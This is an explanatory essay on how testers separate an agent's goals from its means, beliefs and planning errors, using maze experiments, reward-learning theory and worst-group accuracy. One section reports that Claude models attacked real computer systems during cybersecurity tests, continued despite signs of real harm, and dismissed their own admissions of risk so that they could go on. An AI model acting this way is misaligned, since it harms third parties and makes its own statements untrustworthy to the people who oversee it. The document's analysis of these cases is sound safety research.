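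Full runs from the normal starting point show what the agent will do in that environment, but their results combine how often it reaches a situation with what it does there. Suppose two agents both choose the proxy goal 90% of the time at a junction. The first reaches the junction in 2% of its runs, and the second in 40%. The first agent therefore chooses the proxy there in 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of full runs, and the second in 36%. If the tester starts both agents at the junction instead, each chooses the proxy in 90% of runs.

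A tester who used only full runs might think that the first agent had learned the intended goal almost perfectly, and one who used only resets would not notice that the second agent goes wrong 20 times as often in full runs. The 1.8% is the right figure for predicting how the first agent behaves in the current environment, but the 90% becomes more important if the environment may change. If a blocked corridor sent the first agent through the junction in 40% of its runs, it would go wrong in 36% of them, even though its policy had not changed.

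Full runs are also an inefficient way to study rare situations. In 100 full runs of the first agent, the tester has a 16% chance of never seeing it choose the proxy. In 1,000 runs, the agent reaches the junction about 20 times. If it chooses the proxy in 18 of those, the 95% interval for how often it does so at the junction is about 70% to 97%. With 1,000 resets to the junction, the interval would be about 88% to 92%. But resets hardly improve the estimate that the agent chooses the proxy in 1.8% of full runs, because most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from how often the agent reaches the junction.

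Multiplying the two rates assumes that an agent behaves the same way at the junction however it got there. The tester can check this by comparing the agent's choices after resets with its choices when it reaches the junction in full runs. If the first agent chose the proxy after 90% of resets but on only half of its visits in full runs, its choice would depend on something earlier in the run.

How often each agent reaches the junction may be evidence about its goal. If the proxy lies just beyond the junction, an agent that pursues the proxy has a reason to go there, and a reset hides this because the tester places the agent at the junction. Or the second agent's usual route may just happen to pass through the junction. The tester can check by moving the proxy to another part of the maze and seeing whether the second agent still reaches the junction in 40% of its runs.

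## Separating means from ends

If a tester moves an object and the agent follows it, the agent was pursuing the object, but it may want the object only as a means to something else. In that case the object is an instrumental goal, whereas an agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake. The two kinds of goal lead to the same behaviour as long as the means works. For example, an agent that values keys and an agent that values what keys open will both pick up a key.

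### Why seeing the means says little about the end

Suppose a maze contains a key, a locked chest and a locked exit, and the key opens both. A tester thinks the agent is equally likely to be after keys, chests or the exit. An agent after keys or chests picks up the key in 95% of runs, and an agent after the exit does so in 90%, because it occasionally finds another way out. If the agent picks up the key, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal:

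P(goal | pickup) = P(pickup | goal) × P(goal) / P(pickup)

Here P(pickup) is the average probability of a pickup over the three goals, or 0.93. The probability of each goal hardly changes from one third. Now suppose the tester unlocks the chest and the exit, so the key is no longer needed to open them. An agent pursuing either one still touches the key in 15% of runs because the key lies on the way.

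| Goal | Pickup rate, key useful | Probability after a pickup | Pickup rate, key useless | Probability after a pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Chests | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Exit | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

One run with the useless key does more to distinguish keys from chests as the agent's goal than many runs with the useful one. If the agent picked up the useful key in all ten of ten runs, the two goals would still be equally probable, at 0.39 each. If it leaves the useless key alone in one run, the probability that it is after keys falls to 0.03. Neither result distinguishes chests from the exit as the goal, and testing that requires a different maze.

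The 0.76 also depends on which explanations the tester considers. If the tester added a fourth, equally likely at the start, it might be that the agent has a habit of picking up keys, formed in mazes where they were always useful. An agent with this habit would also pick up the useless key in 95% of runs, so after one pickup the keys and habit explanations would each have a probability of 0.43. More runs of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

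Many means besides keys raise the same problem. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, credits Omohundro and Bostrom with the thesis that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, are useful for a wide range of final goals. If so, a tester who sees an AI system acquire resources learns little about its final goal. Studies of instrumental behaviour in realistic office and computing tasks face the same difficulty. Fourie explains such aims with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which holds that a means is necessary only given a certain end. In Fourie's account, whether the means is necessary also depends on the environment in which the system pursues that end. The tester doesn't know the end, but can change the environment so that the end no longer requires the means.

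### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues separated means from ends with a maze game in which the agent picks up a key by touching it and uses up one key for every chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes reversed that ratio, which made half the keys useless.

In the test mazes, the agent routinely took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys earned it nothing, and the delay lowered its discounted return. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, a strategy that works well where chests are plentiful. They suggest that this strategy was easier to learn because the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

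It is less clear why the agent collected keys. An agent whose goal was to own keys would avoid chests, since opening one uses up a key, but this agent opened chests. It also occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen. It already had those keys, so it was probably heading for anything that looked like a key. The paper doesn't report how often any of this happened, or how many of the surplus keys lay on the agent's way to a chest.

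Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. The agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, which makes the returns easier to compare. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, agents overvalued keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys. The agents that overvalued keys still did well in mazes with few keys and collected keys efficiently in mazes with many, so they had not lost their abilities.

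### A language model and a useless key

The mouse-like agents in these games encountered keys only in their training mazes. A language model has also been trained on text about keys, and may associate them with progress in games. Arghal and colleagues tested whether this association affects GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose steps through text mazes they scored. They instructed the model to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

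They first checked whether the model's performance depended on irrelevant features of a maze, such as which way the route runs. They took 300 mazes without keys and changed each in four ways: they reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows with its columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the maze's size, wall density and shortest path length. Neither the success rate nor the share of optimal steps changed significantly. The smallest of the eight p-values was 0.18, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

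They then made about 100 runs in each of three kinds of maze with a key. In the first kind, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

In the second kind, Arghal and colleagues removed the door. The model now picked up the key in 17% of runs and reached the goal in 98.9%. They interpret the 17% as a sign that a useless object can distract the model, and note that 75% of its non-optimal steps led towards the key. But under 3% of its steps were non-optimal, and they don't report how often a random wrong step would lead towards the key. They also don't report the incidental contact rate, so some of the 17% may be accidental. The drop from 100% to 17% is more informative, because a model that pursued keys for their own sake would have kept collecting them. This model evidently fetched the key mainly because of the door.

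The third kind, discussed earlier, had a useless key on one of two equally short paths. The model collected this key in 67.3% of runs (95% interval about 58% to 77%). Chance is an unlikely explanation if the model would otherwise have taken each path half the time.

But without the key, the model may not have split evenly between the paths. Arghal and colleagues ran it in the same mazes without the key but don't report how often it took each path. If it took the path in question 60% of the time in those runs, the key's apparent effect would shrink to 7 percentage points, about one standard error. The reflected and rotated mazes don't rule out an uneven split. A model that always turned right when two paths were equally short would still take only optimal steps, so it would score the same in a maze and its mirror image.

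Arghal and colleagues also say that the key lowered the success rate, but the two rates given earlier, 75.5% and 71.4%, differ by less than one standard error. These rates match 74 and 70 successes out of 98. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the key's effect runs from a 16-point drop to an 8-point rise.

Each run with a key had a matching run without one, which could make the comparison more precise. The paper doesn't report how many pairs had different outcomes. The evidence of harm would be strongest if the key turned four successes into failures and never did the reverse. But chance alone would make all four differences go the same way 12.5% of the time, so even that result would not show that the key does any harm. A tester using unpaired runs would need about 1,800 of each kind to have an 80% chance of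 detecting a real difference of this size.

The paper's last piece of evidence is that runs with and without the key overlapped by only about 66% in the squares they visited. That figure also needs a baseline, such as the overlap between two runs without a key, because those would differ too whenever the model took different paths.

The instructions may explain part of the model's attraction to keys. For every maze, even those with no door, they described how keys open doors and told the model that it must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that collects a useless key may be following that sentence too literally. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by leaving out the paragraph about keys, or by keeping it but calling the key something else.

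In principle, the model's internal activations could show whether it plans to visit the key. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to predict the model's upcoming actions from its activations. After the model had reasoned about its move, this network predicted the next action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it predicted all of the first five actions correctly in at most about 7% of cases, and they used it only in mazes without keys.

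### When a reward function treats the means as the end

Confusing means with ends can do more harm than wasting a few steps on keys, as the agents have done so far. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that it can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their paper is about reward functions learned from people's choices, but a tester who confuses an agent's means with its ends makes the same mistake. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If her assistant concludes that she likes vegetables, it will serve her more of them. But she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case she would be better off with a healthier ice cream.

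Their main example has three states:

- In the common state, each step earns 0. When the system tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental state comes next. Each step there costs 1, and the system can stay or move on.
- The terminal state earns a large reward, M, and then sends the system back to the common state.

The best policy is always to move on. It earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is about 0.97 if M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

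Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of x instead of −1. By this function, staying there earns x per step, while always moving on earns ε(x + M)/(1 + 2ε). Staying is better whenever

x > εM / (1 + ε)

which in this case is 0.99. So a reward of just 1 for the means, when the end is worth 100, is enough to make the system stop one step short of the end and stay there for good.

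Marklund and colleagues define the general mistake as a mixture of reward and value, where value includes the rewards that a state leads to. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, the instrumental state has a value of about 97 relative to the common state and the terminal state about 99, because the two are only one step apart. The mistaken reward function, up to scale and an added constant, is

(1 − β)r + βV

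where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is the degree of confusion. In this case a β of just over 0.02 is enough to cause the worst outcome. For any β above zero, however small, the same thing happens if M is large enough and ε small enough.

The mixture can arise from a common way of learning rewards. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clips. If they also consider what each clip leads to, the method counts that future value as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip is a single step, the learned reward can equal the value, apart from a constant. In their example, the system then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

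Rewarding progress is not always a mistake. The formula by Cao and colleagues for all the reward functions that fit one policy also adds the value of the current state, but it subtracts the discounted value of the next state. A system that stays near the goal therefore gains almost nothing from these two terms. Without the subtraction, it would collect the value of the current state again at every step.

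The example requires that the system can reach the end only rarely but can repeat the means without limit. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward. Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition is probably too strict for most real cases, so the theorem is better evidence that severe failures are possible than that they are common.

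The same conditions help explain why the agent in keys and chests usually lost only time. A key disappears when the agent touches it, so the agent eventually runs out. When the agent got stuck for the rest of a run, it was trying to collect the keys in the inventory display, which never disappear. A test that offers only a few keys may therefore make an attachment to keys look less serious than it is.

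### Five designs

A tester who suspects that an agent treats a means as an end can change the environment in five ways. If the agent still pursues the means after a change, it may want the means for its own sake, but the last column of the table lists other possible explanations.

| Design | Example | An agent that wants only the end | Other explanations if the agent still pursues the means |
|---|---|---|---|
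| Make the means useless | Remove the locked door | ignores the key | habit, distraction, a belief that the key has a use |
| Supply it in advance | Start the run with the key in hand | goes straight to the door | habit, distraction, not registering that it has the key |
| Grant the end directly | Open all the chests at the start | has no reason to fetch keys | nothing better to do, another end that keys serve |
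| Raise the price | Make the way to the key longer | takes another route once the key costs more than it saves | habit, misjudged distances |
| Lengthen the run | Continue after the last chest | stops collecting | habit, stocking up for later |

**Making the means useless** works best with a second object that is as conspicuous as the key but never had a use. If the agent visits both equally often, it is probably distracted by objects in general. If it visits only the key, the cause could still be habit or a belief that the key will open something.

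**Supplying the means in advance** leaves the locked door in place, so the maze looks more familiar. Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Gopher, a language model from 2021. Gopher had to evaluate sums such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. All ten examples in the prompt had two unknowns. Gopher did well on sums with one or three unknowns. But when the sum was 6 + 2, which had no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before it answers. Gopher may equally have been copying the examples, which all began with a question. Adding a few examples with no unknowns would help to show whether the questions came from the prompt.

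**Granting the end** also has a drawback. If all the chests are open, an agent that wanted only chests has nothing left to gain, so it loses nothing by collecting keys. The tester should leave something else of value in the maze, so that the agent has to give it up to fetch a key.

**Lengthening the detour** to the means measures how much the agent wants it. Suppose the exit is 10 steps away by an open path and 6 steps away through a locked door. An agent that wants only the exit fetches the key if doing so adds fewer than 4 steps. If the agent keeps fetching the key until the detour adds 9 steps, the key itself seems to be worth about 5 steps to it. An agent with a fixed habit would fetch the key however long the detour. The two-path mazes given to GPT-OSS-20B tested only the case where fetching the key took no extra steps, in which even a slight preference can decide the choice.

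How the tester makes the key harder to reach also matters. A key farther away is usually less conspicuous, so a distracted agent would also fetch it less often and would seem to be weighing the effort. The tester can avoid most of this problem by leaving the key where it is and adding a wall that forces a detour.

**Lengthening the run** lets the agent reach a point where the means is no longer useful. Shah and colleagues did this in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and -1 for being caught by a monster. If it has a shield when a monster catches it, it loses nothing, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and then switch to apples.

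One group of agents trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and was tested on runs of 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps, though they did not ignore apples. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, these two groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, so those pickups were probably accidental.

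The apples make this a good test because the agents gave up real reward for useless shields. Still, they may have been stocking up in case the monsters came back. An agent can hold at most ten shields, so a tester could check whether it still heads for shields once it has ten.

Habit appears in most rows of the table, but combining two designs can narrow down the kind of habit. Suppose an agent fetches the key in 96% of runs when it needs one, fetches it in 30% when there is no door, and bumps into an invisible key in 15%. The tester next starts the agent with a key in hand and the door in place. If the agent fetches a second key in about 30% of runs, it responds to its need for a key, and its remaining tendency to fetch keys is weak. If it fetches one in 90%, it has probably learned to fetch a key whenever it sees a locked door, whether or not it already has one.

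GPT-OSS-20B's drop from 100% to 17% fits both possibilities, because removing the door removes both the need for the key and the sight of the door. The missing test would be easy to run, since the model's instructions already state whether it is carrying a key.

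## Separating goals from beliefs and planning errors

Beliefs complicate every test of goals, because an action depends on what the agent wants, what it believes and how well it plans. An agent that fetches a useless key may believe that the key still opens something. Or suppose a mouse runs to the upper right corner of a maze it can only partly see. It may want to be in the corner. It may want cheese and expect to find it there because it always did in training. Or it may know that the cheese is elsewhere but have planned its route badly.

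These explanations lead to different predictions. A mouse with a false belief about where the cheese is will go to the cheese once it sees it, while a mouse that wants the corner will not. A mouse that plans badly might reach the cheese if the route were easier.

A shortcut test on a classifier doesn't require separating goals from beliefs and planning errors. If a network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", it has relied on texture rather than shape, which is all the tester wanted to know.

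### One policy, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The tester sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and wants to recover R.

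They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Three such degenerate pairs fit any mouse, whatever it does:

- The planner always produces π, and every reward is 0. The mouse wants nothing and follows fixed habits.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The mouse wants to do exactly what it does, so it never makes a mistake.
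- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Every step the mouse takes is a mistake by its own standard.

The same reversal of signs works on any pair of goal and planner. A mouse that seeks cheese skilfully behaves just like one that hates cheese but plans so badly that it always ends up at the cheese. Testing in more mazes helped with Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, but it doesn't help here, because the two mice behave identically in every maze.

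Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual approach of choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of a pair also adds very little code.

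Describing an agent as wanting cheese and taking the shortest path to it is not much simpler than describing it as having only habits, because the habits don't have to be listed for every maze. The planner can contain the rule "take the shortest path to the cheese" while the reward function stays at zero. The two descriptions give nearly the same program, with the parts labeled differently.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but their argument for this is weaker. They note that a reasonable pair for a human has to specify the exact strength of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. This shows that the pair is complicated, but not that a much shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If an agent chooses its actions by planning towards a goal, the shortest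 program for its behaviour may well contain that planner and that goal. Even then, the pair with reversed signs would be almost as short, so we could not confidently distinguish a love of cheese from a hatred of it by simplicity alone.

### Modest assumptions about planning

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, since they often agree about each other's preferences. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of agent, some optimal and others biased, in grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One biased agent sets out for a large reward but stays at a smaller one it reaches on the way, because it overvalues whatever is close. A tester who ignored this bias might conclude that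 the agent had wanted the smaller reward all along.

The team assumed that each agent plans in the same way in similar grids, and trained a neural network to imitate its planning. This assumption is not enough to infer the agent's rewards, since an agent could consistently do the opposite of what it wants. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal, so the network starts as an imitation of an optimal planner, or that the tester already knows the agent's rewards in some of the grids. To score each method, they had an optimal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned.

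| Assumption about the agent's planning | Share of maximum reward, average over all agents |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisy, but better actions more likely | 79.7% |
| Learned, with no further assumption | 2.6% |
| Learned, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned, with rewards known in some grids | 89.5% |

Starting close to optimal thus turned almost complete failure into a useful result. But the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the team used an exact planning algorithm instead, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from optimal agents, compared with about 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. However, a precise model of planning can be nearly worthless when it is wrong. The exact algorithm recovered only 8.7% from agents that were optimal apart from random noise.

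*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives conditions under which a slightly wrong model of the agent leads to only slightly wrong inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how an agent's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

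Goals are easier to separate from planning errors in a trained agent than in a person, because testers can measure the agent's planning ability in mazes where both goals require the same route. They still have to assume that the agent plans equally well in the test mazes, and Shah, Gundotra and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

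An agent that plans well can still act on a false belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But perhaps he was almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he was carrying a book due the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the return box.

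*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied how people interpret such cases by showing 16 people animations of a hungry student choosing between Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks. In one animation, he sees the Korean truck, walks past it to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had falsely believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building. A tester who recorded only which truck he reached would have concluded that he liked Korean food best.

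Their model makes the same inference with Bayes' rule. For a single action, it is

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D is what the agent desires, S is the actual situation, and O is what the agent sees. B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after it sees O, and ∝ means "is proportional to". From right to left, the factors describe how plausible the beliefs, desires and situation were initially, what the agent can see from where it stands, how it should revise its beliefs, and how well the action serves its desires given those revised beliefs.

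Across 73 animations, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of the student's desires and at 0.78 with their judgements of his beliefs. For a simpler model, in which the student always knows where every truck is, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A tester who leaves out beliefs may therefore also get the goals wrong. Later work such as *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) still assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which leaves only its goal and the state of the environment to infer.

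Beliefs were harder to infer than desires, and a crude rule based on the student's direction of movement predicted people's judgements of the student's beliefs about as well as the full model did (0.77). These correlations measure agreement with human viewers, not with the truth, because an animated student has no beliefs to check. The team left out five animations in which the student's path made no sense for any rational agent, but trained agents may take many such paths. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of the work by proposing a model of the agent and then adjusting it to the problem.

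### What past behaviour leaves open

A tester may also want to predict what an agent will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that the agent's beliefs limit such predictions even when the tester knows its goal exactly.

A world model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of rules about what causes what. The agent need not contain anything that looks like these rules, as long as it acts as if it followed them. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, where utility runs from 0 to 1. An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model correctly predicts the results of every decision there. It is weakly predictable in a changed environment if the tester can rule out at least one decision because no world model that fits the observations makes that decision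 the best one.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. In training, Z is 1 for 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. The system is grounded, so its beliefs match these facts.

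Now the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. Treatment 1 seems the obvious choice. But the patients whose blood pressure would otherwise have been 0 may differ in other ways, such as fitness, and nobody has seen how they respond when Z is 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything observed in training and disagree about these patients:

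| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both world models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under world model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under world model B | 80% | 40% |

A system with world model A would choose treatment 1, and one with world model B would choose treatment 0. The tester cannot know which model the system has learned.

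Among the patients whose Z was already 1, those helped by treatment 1 make up 40% of all patients and those helped by treatment 0 make up 20%, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2. If the remaining 60% of patients all benefited from only one of the treatments, that lead would rise or fall by 0.6, so it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express this range as two bounds, which give each treatment's worst-case lead over the other as −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. Because both are negative, the tester can rule out neither treatment.

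Their theorem gives the general condition. If outcomes are simply good or bad and the agent has no other information about the case, the tester can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(good, z) > P_d*(good, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here z is the condition the change imposes, P_d(good, z) is how often z and a good outcome occurred together in training under decision d, and P_d*(z) is how often z occurred under d*. The left side is the worst case for d, in which every patient not observed under z does badly, and the right side is the best case for d*, in which every such patient does well.

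Suppose instead that 90% of the training patients had a Z of 1, and that patients who both had a Z of 1 and were treated successfully made up 80% of all patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. The tester can then rule out treatment 0, because 0.8 is greater than 0.2 plus the 0.1 of patients without a Z of 1. If the decision does not affect how often z occurs, the condition can hold only if z was present in more than half of the training cases. The guarantee therefore covers changes that make a common situation universal, but not those that introduce a rare one. If a mouse's cheese was always in the corner during training, the tester cannot rule out any decision for when the cheese is elsewhere, because that situation never occurred.

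When the condition fails, two world models fit all the data but favour different decisions, so a better analysis of the same data would not help. Observing the agent grounded in more environments can narrow the bounds. If everyone knows that blood pressure has changed but not how, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observations give no information about the agent's choice.

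All of this assumes that the agent pursues the utility the tester has recorded. If it instead pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases with a good recorded outcome, the bounds in the example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the tester knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the recorded outcome, both bounds fall to −1. These are worst cases. A tester who considers some world models more plausible than others can predict more, but only by relying on assumptions that the behaviour does not support.

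### Changing what the agent knows

The tester can give the agent new information and observe its response instead of predicting it. This changes only what the agent knows, while the goal, the walls and the distances stay the same. For example, the tester can put a window in a wall so that the mouse sees early on that the corner is empty and the cheese is elsewhere. If the mouse still goes to the corner, it probably wants the corner, provided it took in what the window showed.

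That condition matters a lot. Suppose both goals are equally likely at first, and a mouse goes where its goal and beliefs lead it in 95% of runs. If a mouse that wants cheese doesn't register the view through the window, it still expects cheese in the corner.

| Chance that the mouse registers the view | Probability that it wants the corner, if it still goes there | Probability that it wants cheese, if it turns away |
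|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.74 |

If the mouse turns away, that is fairly good evidence about its goal even if the tester doubts that the mouse notices much, but going to the corner is good evidence only if the tester can show that the mouse registered the view. The CoinRun agent may not have represented the coin internally at all, in which case showing it a coin would have given it no information.

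To check whether the mouse uses what it sees through the window, the tester can use the same window to show something that matters for both goals, such as a closed gate on the only short route to either target. If the mouse takes the detour before it reaches the gate, it is using what it sees. The tester can also use a window that shows only a blank wall to check whether windows themselves disturb the mouse.

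The tester can also require a detour to get information. Suppose a short side passage gives a view of the whole maze. A mouse that wants cheese but is unsure where the cheese is should go and look, while a mouse that wants the corner has no reason to. But a mouse that wants cheese and is certain it's in the corner wouldn't look either, so not looking is weak evidence that the mouse wants the corner itself.

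Detecting planning errors requires a different change. If the mouse goes to cheese three steps away but ignores cheese thirty steps away, it may be unable to plan the longer route, or it may care less about distant cheese. Marking the route on the floor makes the planning easier without shortening the walk. If the mouse then fetches the distant cheese, it had a planning problem, unless it follows floor markings even when they don't lead to cheese.

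### A disputed belief in a real case

Anthropic had to separate beliefs from goals when its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three such incidents in July. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated.

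Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew that interpretation. It attributed the models' actions to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let them continue. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

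The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement at only about 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise the signs, but not in the middle of the task.

Anthropic's researchers then restarted the model from chosen points in the record, edited the evidence it saw and let it continue. At one of these points, stronger signs that the target was a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted this way only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have done so less often.

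The result is less conclusive than those figures suggest, because a second measure of belief changed much less. When the researchers asked the model afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases with the stronger signs and 10% without them, with wide margins of error. So the edits may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed.

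Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the model from continuing on its original route. In 22% of the continuations after that statement, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This fits an agent that gives some weight to real harm, but so little that it stops only when it is nearly certain the harm is real. Such an agent has both a false belief and a bad trade-off, and correcting the belief a little would not change what it does.

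The model's beliefs also seemed to change to fit its actions. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. This is a problem for Baker and colleagues' version of joint inference, which derives an agent's beliefs from what it sees and what it believed before. If an agent also believes whatever suits its plan, the tester can't treat its beliefs as a separate cause of its behaviour.

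The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its belief that it had permission therefore affected its behaviour, though it had hardly tried to check that belief.

A third model, built for internal research, stopped as soon as it identified its surroundings as real. When the researchers restarted it, however, it carried on with the attack in most continuations, so a corrected belief alone may not explain why it stopped.

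Some of this persistence may have come from a tendency to continue what the model was already doing, rather than from its goals or beliefs. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of continuations when it had just read a reminder of the permitted targets, compared with 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Every restarted run also began with a record of the model's earlier steps, sometimes including harmful ones. A test that supplies new information only late in a run may therefore measure how hard the agent is to interrupt as well as which goals it pursues.

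## Searching for the environment variant where the agent fails worst

In the tests so far, someone first suspected a particular proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, and then built variants to check for it. A tester can also have a program search through many variants for the one where the agent does worst. This search can expose a failure nobody suspected, but what it finds depends heavily on how the tester measures "worst".

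### Worst-group accuracy

The usual measure for classifiers is worst-group accuracy. The tester sorts the test inputs into groups, one for each combination of correct label and shortcut, and reports the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used this measure to compare training methods.

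The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The two labels (waterbird and landbird) and two backgrounds (water and land) make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average is high because the difficult groups are small. The same happened on photographs of celebrities, where a network that had to tell blond hair from dark scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

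Sagawa and colleagues used the same measure in training. They trained networks to reduce the error in whichever group had the highest error, and added a strong penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

Looking for the worst case can also turn up mistakes in the test itself. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three of the species labelled as waterbirds in this dataset are landbirds. A classifier that recognises them correctly is marked wrong, and a few such labelling errors have a large effect on measured accuracy in a small group.

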